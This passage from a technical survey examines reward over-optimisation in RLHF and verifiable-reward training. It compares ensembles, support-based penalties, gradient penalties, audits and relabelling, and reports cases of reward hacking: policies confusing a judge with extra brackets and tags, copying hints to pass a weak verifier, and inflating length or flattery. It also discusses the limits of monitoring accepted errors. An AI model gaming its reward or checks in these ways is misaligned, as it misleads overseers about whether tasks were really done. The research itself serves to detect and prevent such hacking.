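The idea of acting on a low estimate comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones to check its estimates. If an action is rare in the record, its estimated value may be far too high. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimated ones. RLHF with a fixed set of labels has the same problem.

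A short argument shows what pessimism can achieve. Let low(y) be an estimate that never exceeds the intended reward r\*(y), and let π be the policy with the highest average value of low. For any other policy π′:

average r\* under π ≥ average low under π ≥ average low under π′ = average r\* under π′ − average of [r\* − low] under π′

The policy π therefore falls short of π′ by at most the average uncertainty about the rewards of the outputs π′ would produce. If some policy does well using only outputs whose rewards are known precisely, π does about as well, however uncertain the other rewards are. Ordinary maximisation lacks this guarantee because its loss also depends on how much the reward model overrates the outputs the policy chooses.

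The argument works only if low(y) is never too high. An ensemble's lowest score meets this condition only if, for every output, at least one member's score isn't too high.

### Five reward models for the four answers

Suppose five reward models all score answers A, B and C in the running example at 1, 2 and 3. Four of them score D at 10, and the fifth scores it at −10. The table shows how each way of combining the scores rates D, and the best intended reward that a KL-penalised policy can then reach with a well-chosen β.

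| Reward used in training | Score for D | Best β | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member that overrates D | 10 | 2.6 | 1.30 |
| Mean of five | 6 | 1.3 | 1.34 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −26 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Lowest of five | −10 | 0.88 | 1.38 |

When the ensemble's lowest score is used as the reward, D's share falls to almost zero, so the engineer can weaken the KL penalty. The share of B, the careful answer, then rises to 49%, compared with 36% under the single reward model at β = 2.5. The share of C, the long and flattering answer, also rises, to 11%. The intended reward stops rising at about 1.38 because every ensemble member scores C at 3 when it deserves 0, so weakening the penalty further would add more C than B.

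Without a KL penalty, a policy that maximised the lowest score would always write C and earn an intended reward of 0. The pessimistic guarantee doesn't apply here, because the lowest score for C is too high. If it did apply, it would guarantee the policy a reward of 2, since the members score B correctly. If just one of the five members had scored C at 0, the engineer could have brought the intended reward as close to 2 as they liked.

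### What the 2023 experiments found

Ensembles deal well with accidental high scores like D's. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed this in a small grid world with two rooms joined by a doorway, where an agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The researchers trained one agent while a reward model learned from comparisons of its behaviour, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

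With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned close to nothing. The first agent spent most of its time in the inside room, so few comparisons covered the outside one, and the reward model sometimes gave places there very high scores by accident. When McKinney and colleagues used the mean of five reward models instead, every new agent did at least as well as the first.

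Even the mean helped here, because the members had different accidental peaks. If the members' errors at a given point are independent and equally large on average, the error of the mean of five is typically about 45% as large as one member's. An optimiser is then less likely to find a false peak higher than the real reward.

McKinney and colleagues also trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. When the first agent practised more between rounds of labelling, it performed better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward performed worse. The researchers suggest that the comparisons had become concentrated on good running and so gave little information about how to get from bad running to good. A policy can therefore behave well throughout its own training while much of its reward remains unsettled. The experiments used simple environments, and extra practice had no such effect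 in the grid world.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles on language models. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data, varying only the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

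They first used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. An ensemble of reward models with 44 million parameters gave final scores about 30% higher than the models gave individually when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Over-optimisation did not occur when they used the ensemble's lowest score or penalised its variance, but it did occur when they used the mean score with noisy labels.

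Under PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the opening section, the two conservative scores reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, and performance fell significantly. In these experiments, the ensemble guarded against enough of the errors that a KL penalty 20 times weaker was sufficient, much as in the four-answer example.

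Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion in the same year. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set both the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model as a reward model five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, responding helpfully in dialogue, and summarising news articles accurately. This gave 25 reward models of each size for each task.

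The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their average accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given 16 candidate responses, two models with different pretraining ranked different responses first more than half the time, on both the Reddit and dialogue tasks. During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining.

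Reward models built on the same pretrained network shared errors. They gave higher scores to each other's top-rated outputs than models built on different networks did. Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed therefore worked better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed. When the largest models were used to choose the best of several Reddit summaries, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 90.0% of the time for an ensemble with different pretraining, 87.3% for one with shared pretraining, and 85.3% for a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model not trained on those preferences found more over-optimisation in the reinforcement learning runs.

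Eisenstein and colleagues also found five hacks that survived even when the reward models had different pretraining. The dialogue policy wrote lists in about half its answers, although only about 8% of the labelled responses contained one. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest string of characters they shared with the original post. Training for factual accuracy produced very short news summaries that left out numbers, since a summary with few claims has few chances to be wrong.

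Later work reduced the computation that ensembles need and tested them on larger models. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), the members share one network and differ only in a final linear layer, or head. An ensemble of three heads reduced the over-optimisation that a single reward model produced. But if shared pretraining already makes the members' errors similar, sharing nearly the whole network may make them more similar.

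Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used ensembles of four reward models as a baseline. The reward models had up to 2.7 billion parameters and the policy had 7 billion, and the policy still over-optimised against the ensembles. So the 2023 result that a conservative ensemble practically eliminates over-optimisation doesn't hold in general, though ensembles usually do better than a single model.

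### What agreement leaves out

The two kinds of surviving error have different causes. In the Reddit data, labellers slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimisation exaggerated this preference. The labels therefore gave some support for scoring length highly, as they did for C. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so as far as Eisenstein and colleagues could tell, the labels didn't favour them, but the ensemble did. A reward model that ignored lists would probably have fitted the labels about as well, but too few members of the ensemble did so to stop the policy from adding them.

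The definition of a settled pair refers to every admissible reading, but an ensemble contains only a sample of them. If 10% of training runs would produce some reading, five independent runs would all miss it 59% of the time, and 25 runs would all miss it 7% of the time. If training never produces a reading, adding members won't reveal it. A network that learns addition from sums below 57 is very unlikely to answer exactly 5 to every larger sum, so an ensemble of such networks wouldn't contain quus. Engineers are happy to exclude quus, but the same architectural biases could also exclude the intended reward, and the members would agree just as closely.

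Agreement among the ensemble's members is therefore evidence that a pair is settled only among the readings that this architecture, pretraining and data make likely. Khosravani's classifiers had a similar limit, but he at least used smoothness bounds to specify which functions counted. An ensemble's class of readings is implicit in its training procedure, and nobody can write it down or check whether it contains the intended reward.

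Searching for high scores makes the problem worse. Suppose each of five members has an independent 30% chance of overrating a strange string. All five would then overrate about 0.24% of strange strings, or 24 in 10,000, and a policy trained on the lowest score is rewarded for finding them. If the members' errors are correlated, as Eisenstein and colleagues found, there will be more such strings.

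Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near a decision boundary, where small differences in training change the classification, but underestimate it far from the training examples. A policy can move its outputs into an area where all the members make the same extrapolation error. Measuring distance from the training data directly might detect this when disagreement between members doesn't.

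### Anchoring to the reward model's training data

Dai and colleagues keep the policy close to the reward model's training data rather than to the base policy's outputs. The two can differ a lot, for example when another model wrote the labelled responses. A KL penalty toward the base policy may then keep the policy producing text unlike the reward model's training data, while discouraging good answers that resemble the labelled ones.

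The reward model has two outputs. One is the usual score, and the other predicts the next token in the labelled responses. A token is unsupported if its predicted probability is at or below a threshold of one in 10,000. During training, any text that has just used an unsupported token gets the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. An answer made only of supported tokens keeps its ordinary reward. The aim is to remove doubtful outputs without changing the ranking of the rest, which a variance penalty can't guarantee.

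Dai and colleagues tested whether the reward model is more accurate on supported responses. They paired responses generated during training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, then compared the reward model's preferences with those of a larger model that stood in for people. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. In two repetitions, the figures were 71.6% and 62.3%, and 74.8% and 59.0%. Unsupported responses became more common as ordinary training continued.

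The stand-in's score kept rising under their method with all three sizes of reward model, while most of the alternatives over-optimised. In a separate test judged by GPT-4o, the policy trained with their method beat the initial model 61.5% of the time after 158 steps. Taking the lowest score from an ensemble gave a win rate of 51.8%, and PPO without a KL penalty fell from 50.8% at 79 steps to 46.8% at 158.

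They also prove that an idealised version of the method keeps improving until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. The proof counts a token as unsupported only if its probability is exactly zero, which almost never happens in real networks. In practice, thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ worked well, but improvement was slower at 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷.

The method assumes that the reward model is accurate wherever its training data provide support, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the reward model is well trained. This assumption fails for C. Labellers saw and liked such answers, so the tokens in them are supported and C keeps its score of 3. Even when every token is supported, labellers may never have labelled a similar answer as a whole. A 200-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of one in 5,000 would pass the test, although the whole string would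 have a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁴⁰.

### Penalising only the doubtful samples

Another option is to keep the KL penalty but apply it only where the reward looks unreliable. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for text-to-image models. In one experiment, the proxy reward measured how accurately software could read the words in an image. An unrestricted model learned to produce readable words on noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

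To measure doubt, He and colleagues compare the proxy with two other reward models, one for visual appeal and one trained on human preferences between images. For each image, they calculate the share of its batch that it beats according to the proxy, then subtract the average share it beats according to the other two. An image that beats 95% of the batch on readable text, but only 20% and 30% on the other measures, gets a doubt score of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The KL penalty applies only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest doubt scores.

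The method also periodically replaces the base policy with the current one as the anchor, and gives good images extra credit for differing from others in their group. The table shows results from training to produce readable text and, separately, to follow complicated descriptions. HPSv3, which was not used in training, is a model of human preferences between images.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Accuracy on descriptions | HPSv3 |
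|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without extra credit for variety | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The GARDO model learned the trained tasks as well as the unpenalised model and lost much less general quality. In a counting test, models trained to draw one to nine objects had to draw ten. The GARDO model succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the unpenalised model and 1% for the base model. But the gate and the moving anchor didn't fully preserve quality by themselves, and on complicated descriptions even the full method scored below the base model on HPSv3.

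The gate is useful if the other two reward models don't share the proxy's errors. This is more plausible here than in an ordinary ensemble, because the models were trained for different purposes. But this also means they can disagree when none of them is wrong. A plain photograph of a correctly spelled sign may deserve both its high score for text and its low score for beauty, yet the gate would mark it as doubtful.

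Moving the anchor risks letting the policy drift further from the original base distribution. If the best KL-penalised policy becomes the new anchor and training repeats, the multiplier on each base probability rises from exp(r/β) to exp(2r/β), as if β had been halved. In the four-answer example, two rounds at β = 2.5 would raise D's share from 0.3% to about 9%. The method then relies entirely on the gate recognising D each time.

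### Preferring flat regions of the reward

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) use the shape of the reward to distinguish hacks from correct high scores. They argue that a hack often exploits a narrow peak in the reward, where a small change to the output would lose most of the score. A correct high score should be more stable, because answers with similar meanings usually deserve similar rewards.

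This is the Lipschitz condition used earlier to define the settled region, applied to the intended reward with constant L. Two outputs within a distance δ of each other then have intended rewards that differ by at most Lδ. Any pair this close whose proxy scores differ by more than some larger gap g must therefore involve an error. If the policy produces such pairs with probability P, Ackermann and colleagues prove that

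extra Bradley–Terry loss of the proxy ≥ 2 [σ(g) − σ(Lδ)]² P

where σ is the logistic function and the extra loss is measured against the intended reward's own loss. With L = 2, δ = 0.2 and g = 3, the bound is about 0.25 × P. A policy with fewer such pairs avoids this particular source of error.

These pairs are hard to search for during training, so the method instead applies a penalty proportional to the squared length of the policy's gradient, which shows how quickly the average reward changes as the network's parameters change. This steers training towards flat regions, where small parameter changes barely affect the reward. For policies that choose continuous actions with random noise of a fixed size, Ackermann and colleagues connect flatness in the parameters with flatness around the chosen actions. Language models choose discrete tokens, so the case for using the method for them rests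 mainly on experiments.

The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 models. For instructions, it shows how often another language model preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer. For primary-school maths problems, it shows the share solved correctly after training against a language-model judge.

| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
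| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths with a judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths with a judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger maths model solved 37.5% of the problems before training, so training without a penalty almost destroyed its ability to solve them. Models trained without a penalty had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The gradient also grew as the hacking began. These are good results for a method that doesn't hold the policy near its base, but the policies were small, and the gradient penalty's advantage on instructions was narrow except in the largest model.

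Ackermann and colleagues also tested moving anchors on Reddit summaries. In theory, repeated resets should lead to the same best policy as a single weaker KL penalty. But a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a fixed anchor, and no single penalty strength matched the resets. They credit the long training between resets, during which the policy settled into flatter regions and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs.

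Flatness indicates correctness only if the intended reward is smooth. In mathematics, changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a correct reward may have a sharp peak. A hack can also be flat. If labellers like flattery, many rewordings of C will score about the same, so a gradient penalty gives the policy little reason to leave them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect regions, although they saw no case of this. Gradient penalties also give no uniform guarantee, for reasons related to wrong rewards on ordinary outputs.

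### Merging reward models into one

Running several reward models throughout training takes a lot of compute. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, instead build variety into a single model by copying each of its feed-forward layers, which process tokens one at a time, into eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training the model on preferences, they average the experts' parameters to produce an ordinary network. The always-active expert gets a weight of 75%, and a sample of 1,000 labelled pairs determines how the remaining 25% is divided among the others.

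With a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, the versions that used four or six routed experts generally did better during PPO than ensembles of four models combined by the mean, the lowest score or the variance penalty. Policies trained with the routed versions were also scored by a larger model standing in for human judgement. Those scores still fell after peaking, but ended well above those for a standard reward model. On held-out preferences, the advantage over ensembles was small. The six-expert version was 60.8% accurate on one set of comparisons, against 60.6% for the best ensemble. The standard reward model was only 44.6% accurate on helpful dialogue, which is below chance, so the improvement over it partly reflects a weak baseline.

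Merging can reduce errors if the experts make different ones and if averaging their parameters roughly averages their scores. Fu and Xue say both are possible but not guaranteed. The merged model returns only one score, so it doesn't show which outputs the experts disagreed about. Unlike an ensemble, it can't be used to lower the reward specifically for those outputs or to refer them to a person. The larger reward model used as a stand-in was trained on the same preference data, so if the labels taught both models to reward flattery, neither reward curve would show the mistake.

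## Wrong or ambiguous rewards on ordinary outputs

None of the methods so far changes the undeserved score of 3 for C, the long and flattering answer that labellers misjudged. The base policy already writes such answers, so a policy can stay inside the settled region and still get worse by writing more of them.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies errors of this kind in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, an automatic check called the verifier replaces the learned reward model. For example, the verifier might run a program against a set of tests. It gives a reward of 1 to a response it accepts and 0 to any other. The paper assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, such as a program that passes the tests but fails on inputs the tests omit. A wrong response that the verifier accepts is called an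 accepted error, or hack.

### How accepted errors spread

The average reward is the share of responses that the verifier accepts, so it is the same whether those responses are right or wrong. Suppose that a prompt has one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, and that training can adjust the score behind each probability separately. Let g be the probability of the correct response and h that of the error. Under plain reward maximisation, the log odds of the error against the correct response change at the rate

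(1 − g − h) × (h − g)

When two kinds of response earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common becomes even more common relative to the other. If the policy starts with 30% correct responses and 39% errors, and both are rewarded equally, the errors increase relative to the correct responses.

Real networks share parameters between responses, which adds a second effect. A change that favours correct responses over rejected ones may also favour errors over correct responses, or correct responses over errors. Moya and colleagues simulated both effects in a one-step choice problem with 48 responses to each of eight prompts. At the start, the verifier accepted two-thirds of the policy's responses. When errors made up 10% of the accepted responses, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Changing only the features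 of the rejected responses could also determine whether correctness fell.

### Exchanging right and wrong answers

An engineer might hope to spot the errors in the training record, meaning the prompts, responses and verdicts, together with anything computed from them, such as the policy's probabilities and gradients. The exchange argument shows that no method using only this record can guarantee success. Suppose that the verifier accepts responses X and Y to a prompt and rejects Z. The verdicts fit both of these assignments of correctness:

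| Response | Verdict | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | accepted | correct | wrong |
| Y | accepted | wrong | correct |
| Z | rejected | wrong | wrong |

We can compare two training runs, one in a world where the first assignment is true and one in a world where the second is. Both start from the same policy and use the same random numbers, so they draw the same prompt and response. The verifier returns the same reward in both, because its output doesn't depend on which assignment is true. The two policies therefore receive the same update and the next step begins with identical records, so by induction the records never differ.

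Any method that works from the record must then do the same thing in both worlds. Success in the first world means making Y less likely without making X less likely, and success in the second means the reverse. No single change to the policy does both. Random choices don't help, because they carry no information about which world is real.

The argument also limits monitoring. If the record is the same whether all accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, an alarm based on it goes off equally often in both cases. Even knowing that some are wrong doesn't show which ones. For any accepted response, two assignments of correctness fit the record, and a monitor's guess about that response is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

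These assignments form a wider class than the readings considered so far. Those readings had to agree with the labels, so they all ranked C too high. Here an accepted response may be wrong, so the class can include an assignment that is correct about an answer like C. But it also includes the opposite assignment, which fits the record as well as quus fits past sums.

The argument rules out a guarantee that holds under *every* compatible assignment. Moya and colleagues state that a method may still succeed on a particular task, and that further knowledge can exclude one of the two assignments. For example, an engineer may know that a correct sorting program never drops an item from its list. If Y drops items on some inputs, the second assignment is impossible and the obstruction disappears. The engineer would still have to show that the available updates can reduce Y without reducing X. The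 result depends largely on the size of the class, just as no unlabelled case was settled when any function counted as a reading.

### A bound without a direction

A KL penalty depends on the policy and its base, but not on which accepted responses are correct, so the exchange argument covers it. The penalty does limit how far the error rate can move. Let K be the KL divergence from the base policy, averaged over prompts. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

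|error rate − base error rate| ≤ √(K/2)

A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a probability to change by at most 0.1, or ten percentage points. At 0.5 nats the limit is 0.5, and from 2 nats upwards it is 1 or more, which places no constraint on the probability. The formula for the divergence needed to make a rare output more likely gives a tighter limit when the base seldom errs. With a base error rate of 1%, 2 nats could raise the rate to at most about 58%.

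We can't tell from either formula whether the error rate will rise or fall. Suppose the base policy gives correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses 30%, 30% and 40% of the time on a prompt. The best KL-penalised policy multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. At β = 0.5, correct responses and accepted errors both rise to about 46%. The penalty keeps their ratio at its base value, so optimising more accurately would not make correct responses more likely relative to errors. If training had already moved the policy towards correct responses, pulling it back towards the base would undo part of that improvement. Moya and colleagues prove this for a related penalty, which holds the relative probability of two accepted responses near its base value.

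The gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues has the same limit. If the verifier accepted every response, the reward would be flat and the penalty would have no effect, however many responses were wrong. In the one-step choice problem, Moya and colleagues tried four strengths of this penalty under a pair of exchanged assignments and recorded how often errors fell while correct responses did not. Under the first assignment, this never happened without the penalty and happened less than a quarter of the time at the greatest strength. Under the second, it always happened without the penalty and never at the greatest strength. This doesn't contradict the good results that Ackermann and colleagues reported on particular tasks.

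### What an audit adds

An audit reveals whether one accepted response is really correct, which rules out every assignment that gives it the other label. With 20 accepted responses, 2²⁰ (1,048,576) assignments are compatible with the verdicts. Each audit halves that number, so five audits leave 32,768. But if nothing connects one response to another, the exchange argument still applies to the 15 unaudited responses. Any benefit to those responses must come from how the network generalises.

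Moya and colleagues use audits to correct training. They calculate the direction in which changing the policy's parameters would raise the probability of the audited errors fastest, remove any part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate, and move the parameters the opposite way. At that moment, the acceptance rate grows as fast as it would have without the correction. Since every accepted response is either correct or an error, any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct responses. For example, suppose that a short stretch of ordinary training would raise errors by 2 percentage points and correct responses by 1. A correction that shifts 2.5 points from errors to correct responses would instead lower errors by 0.5 points and raise correct responses by 3.5.

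The correction has to outweigh the verifier's push towards errors, which is 2 points in this example. A longer-lasting guarantee requires audits that cover every error the policy makes during training, and a correction that keeps a minimum strength in proportion to the errors' share of accepted responses. If q(t) is that share at time t, then

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + [D / (4λκ)] × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the size of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on errors, and D is an upper limit on how strongly the verifier pushes towards them. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, the bound on the share falls towards 5%. Auditing only some of the errors can be enough if they point in roughly the same direction as the rest. The guarantee also relies on exact gradients and on the verifier accepting every correct response. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, total correctness can fall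 even while accepted errors become rarer.

To test the correction with ordinary training steps, Moya and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, a puzzle in which it had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so the verifier accepted the wrong answer if the model copied the hint. They trained the model with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives results on new puzzles, averaged over five runs of 320 training responses each.

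| Policy | Correct | Accepted | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 69.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| With correction, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 98.9% | 1.7% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 99.5% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The step that protects the acceptance rate sped up learning but did not improve final correctness. Without that step, correctness under full auditing finished at 98.4%.

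Moya and colleagues used no KL penalty here, but a limit on divergence from the starting policy would have had trouble excluding the bad outcome while allowing the good one. If we sort responses only into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, moving from the starting policy to the GRPO result takes at least 0.8 nats, and moving to the fully audited policy takes at least 1.0. A limit tight enough to exclude the GRPO result would therefore exclude the fully audited policy too.

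The puzzle is artificial, with an obvious shortcut and perfect audits. Audits can also reveal a correct verdict only if one exists. When people split 60 to 40 between a brief explanation and a thorough one, an auditor who marks one of them wrong is choosing for the designers, and the correction will train the policy to follow that choice.

### Spending a small number of audits

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits on programming problems where a 4-billion-parameter model could define its own test function and have the grader run it. The auditor was the problem's real test suite. At the start of training, 24% of the policy's responses were already wrong but accepted by the weak grader. The budget allowed audits of a third of the responses that the grader accepted.

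Li and colleagues found that random audits failed to remove the errors. After about 30 further steps, errors made up 53% of responses without audits, 46–56% when they audited single responses at random, and 36–52% when they audited whole groups at random. Auditing the groups with the fewest passing responses first almost eliminated errors within about ten steps in all three runs, and took about half as many audits.

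The difference comes from how GRPO compares responses within a group. In a group of 16, a response that passes alone gets an advantage of 3.75, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it. If 12 pass, each passing response gets only 0.56. An audit therefore corrects more when it catches an error that few other responses share.

The score given to a caught error matters as much. A pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If all the passes in a group are errors and each is lowered to 0.5, every response has the same score and the group gives the policy no training signal, while unaudited groups still reinforce errors. Li and colleagues instead gave caught errors −2.5, as far below 0.5 as a pass is above it, which exactly reverses the group's original update. In a comparison that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, errors ended at 46% when caught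 errors scored 0.5 and at 0.04% when they scored −2.5.

Random audits worked for Moya and colleagues partly because their correction was at least as large as the ordinary training step, and they scaled up the correction for each error they caught to account for those they missed. Li and colleagues found that scaled-up corrections also suppressed errors, but in an arithmetic task they made training noisier, and accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 points lower than with Li and colleagues' own method. That method also needed enough audits to work. It failed when they audited 10% of the passing responses and succeeded at 20%.

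They treat the stronger check as reliable, and warn that training would push the policy toward any blind spot in it. The exchange argument applies again to whatever the stronger check wrongly accepts, so it helps to know a verifier's faults before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built tasks with an exact check and then degraded the verifier in seven ways, for instance by adding noise or replacing it with a language-model judge. They could predict which type of failure training would produce by measuring the verifier's errors in advance and doing a short trial run.

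### Relabelling what the policy now writes

With a learned reward, engineers can collect new labels on the trained policy's outputs and refit the reward model. This extends the region where the reward's meaning is settled towards the outputs the policy now produces, instead of holding the policy close to its base distribution. Christiano and colleagues recommended this in 2017.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the cycle four times. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter model standing in for human labellers compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. A new reward model, about a hundredth of that size, was trained on these comparisons, and a 410-million-parameter policy was then trained against it. In the first round, the stand-in's score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its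 base. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at such distances, which are far too large for Pinsker's inequality to give any limit.

Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. The gains became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained under every variant. Restarting the policy from its base each round was also safest. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

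Retraining the reward model can also make its errors worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a reward model trained only on the current policy's outputs, so that the policy determines what the reward model learns next. When the policy exploits an error, the next data set consists largely of outputs that exploit it, and the retrained reward model can reinforce the error. In the paper's small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. For instance, a model that could score answers only by length would have to give the same score to a true answer and a false one of the same length, whatever the labels showed.

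They add a term to the policy's reward that estimates how each output would change the reward model at the next refit. This reduces the policy's incentive to produce outputs that the reward model currently overrates. They report that this prevented the collapse in simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter language model. The analysis may also help explain why Wolf and colleagues got their best results when they kept the old labels, since these still cover outputs that the policy has stopped producing.

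Human labels can be wrong, unlike those in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, where the stand-in labeller was also the final judge. In the four-answer example, relabelling would soon correct D, because labellers would see the policy's garbled strings and dislike them. C would stay at 3. Relabelling would make the estimate of C's lead more precise but no more accurate, because the same labellers would see more flattering answers in each round and keep approving of them.

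## How much capability a confined policy can gain

Even with a perfect reward, a policy that has to stay near its base distribution can improve only by a limited amount, and we can calculate that limit.

### The square-root ceiling

When training maximises the average reward minus β KL(π‖π₀), no policy can score above β ln Z, where Z is the base policy's average of exp(r/β). This follows from the earlier derivation of the best KL-penalised policy. If we measure every score from the base policy's average, r̄, the same fact limits the gain in average reward:

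gain ≤ β KL + β ln(base average of exp[(r − r̄)/β])

The last term depends on how common extreme scores are. A reward is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every number t, the base average of exp[t(r − r̄)] is at most exp(σ²t²/2). Roughly, its extreme scores are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Setting t = 1/β gives

gain ≤ β KL + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, so we can choose the β that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is σ/√(2 KL). The result is

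gain ≤ σ√(2 KL)

A KL divergence of 0.5 nats allows a gain of at most σ, 2 nats allow 2σ, and 8 nats allow 4σ, so doubling the limit always takes four times the divergence. Mroueh (2024, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*) points out that a better training algorithm can't exceed this limit, since σ depends only on the reward and the base policy. If the base policy's rewards follow a normal distribution, the best KL-penalised policy reaches the limit exactly. Fatter tails raise the limit, but Kwa and colleagues showed that they can also let a policy get huge proxy rewards from errors in the proxy.

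The scale σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. In the four-answer example, the base policy's proxy rewards have a standard deviation of 0.51. Using that as σ would give a ceiling of 0.51 × √(2 × 2.57), or about 1.17, but the KL-penalised policy at β = 1 gains 3.13 points of proxy reward with 2.57 nats. The formula still holds because the rare score of 10 for D, the garbled string, makes σ at least 1.38. An engineer who estimated σ from 1,000 ordinary answers would probably never see D and would set the ceiling too low. A gain above that ceiling would be a sign that the policy had found answers missing from the sample.

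For best-of-n sampling, we can bound the divergence without knowing the rewards. Suppose that no two outputs have the same score, and let u be the share of the base policy's outputs that score below the chosen one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹), and since the average of ln u is −1/n, this comes to

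KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Ties between scores can only lower this figure, so in general it is an upper bound. With n = 16 samples per prompt, the bound is about 1.84 nats and the ceiling on the gain is 1.92σ. If rewards are normally distributed, the gain is 1.77σ. Doubling the ceiling would take about 4,200 samples.

If σ describes the proxy, the ceiling limits only the gain in proxy reward. The gain in intended reward may be smaller or negative, because training uses the available divergence to raise the proxy. Mroueh proves that the bound on the intended gain falls below σ√(2 KL) when the proxy overestimates the intended reward by a growing amount as the policy moves away from its base. The proof assumes this overestimation, so experiments are needed to measure its size.

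### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

The founding measurement came from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

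They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gain = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (a − b ln d)

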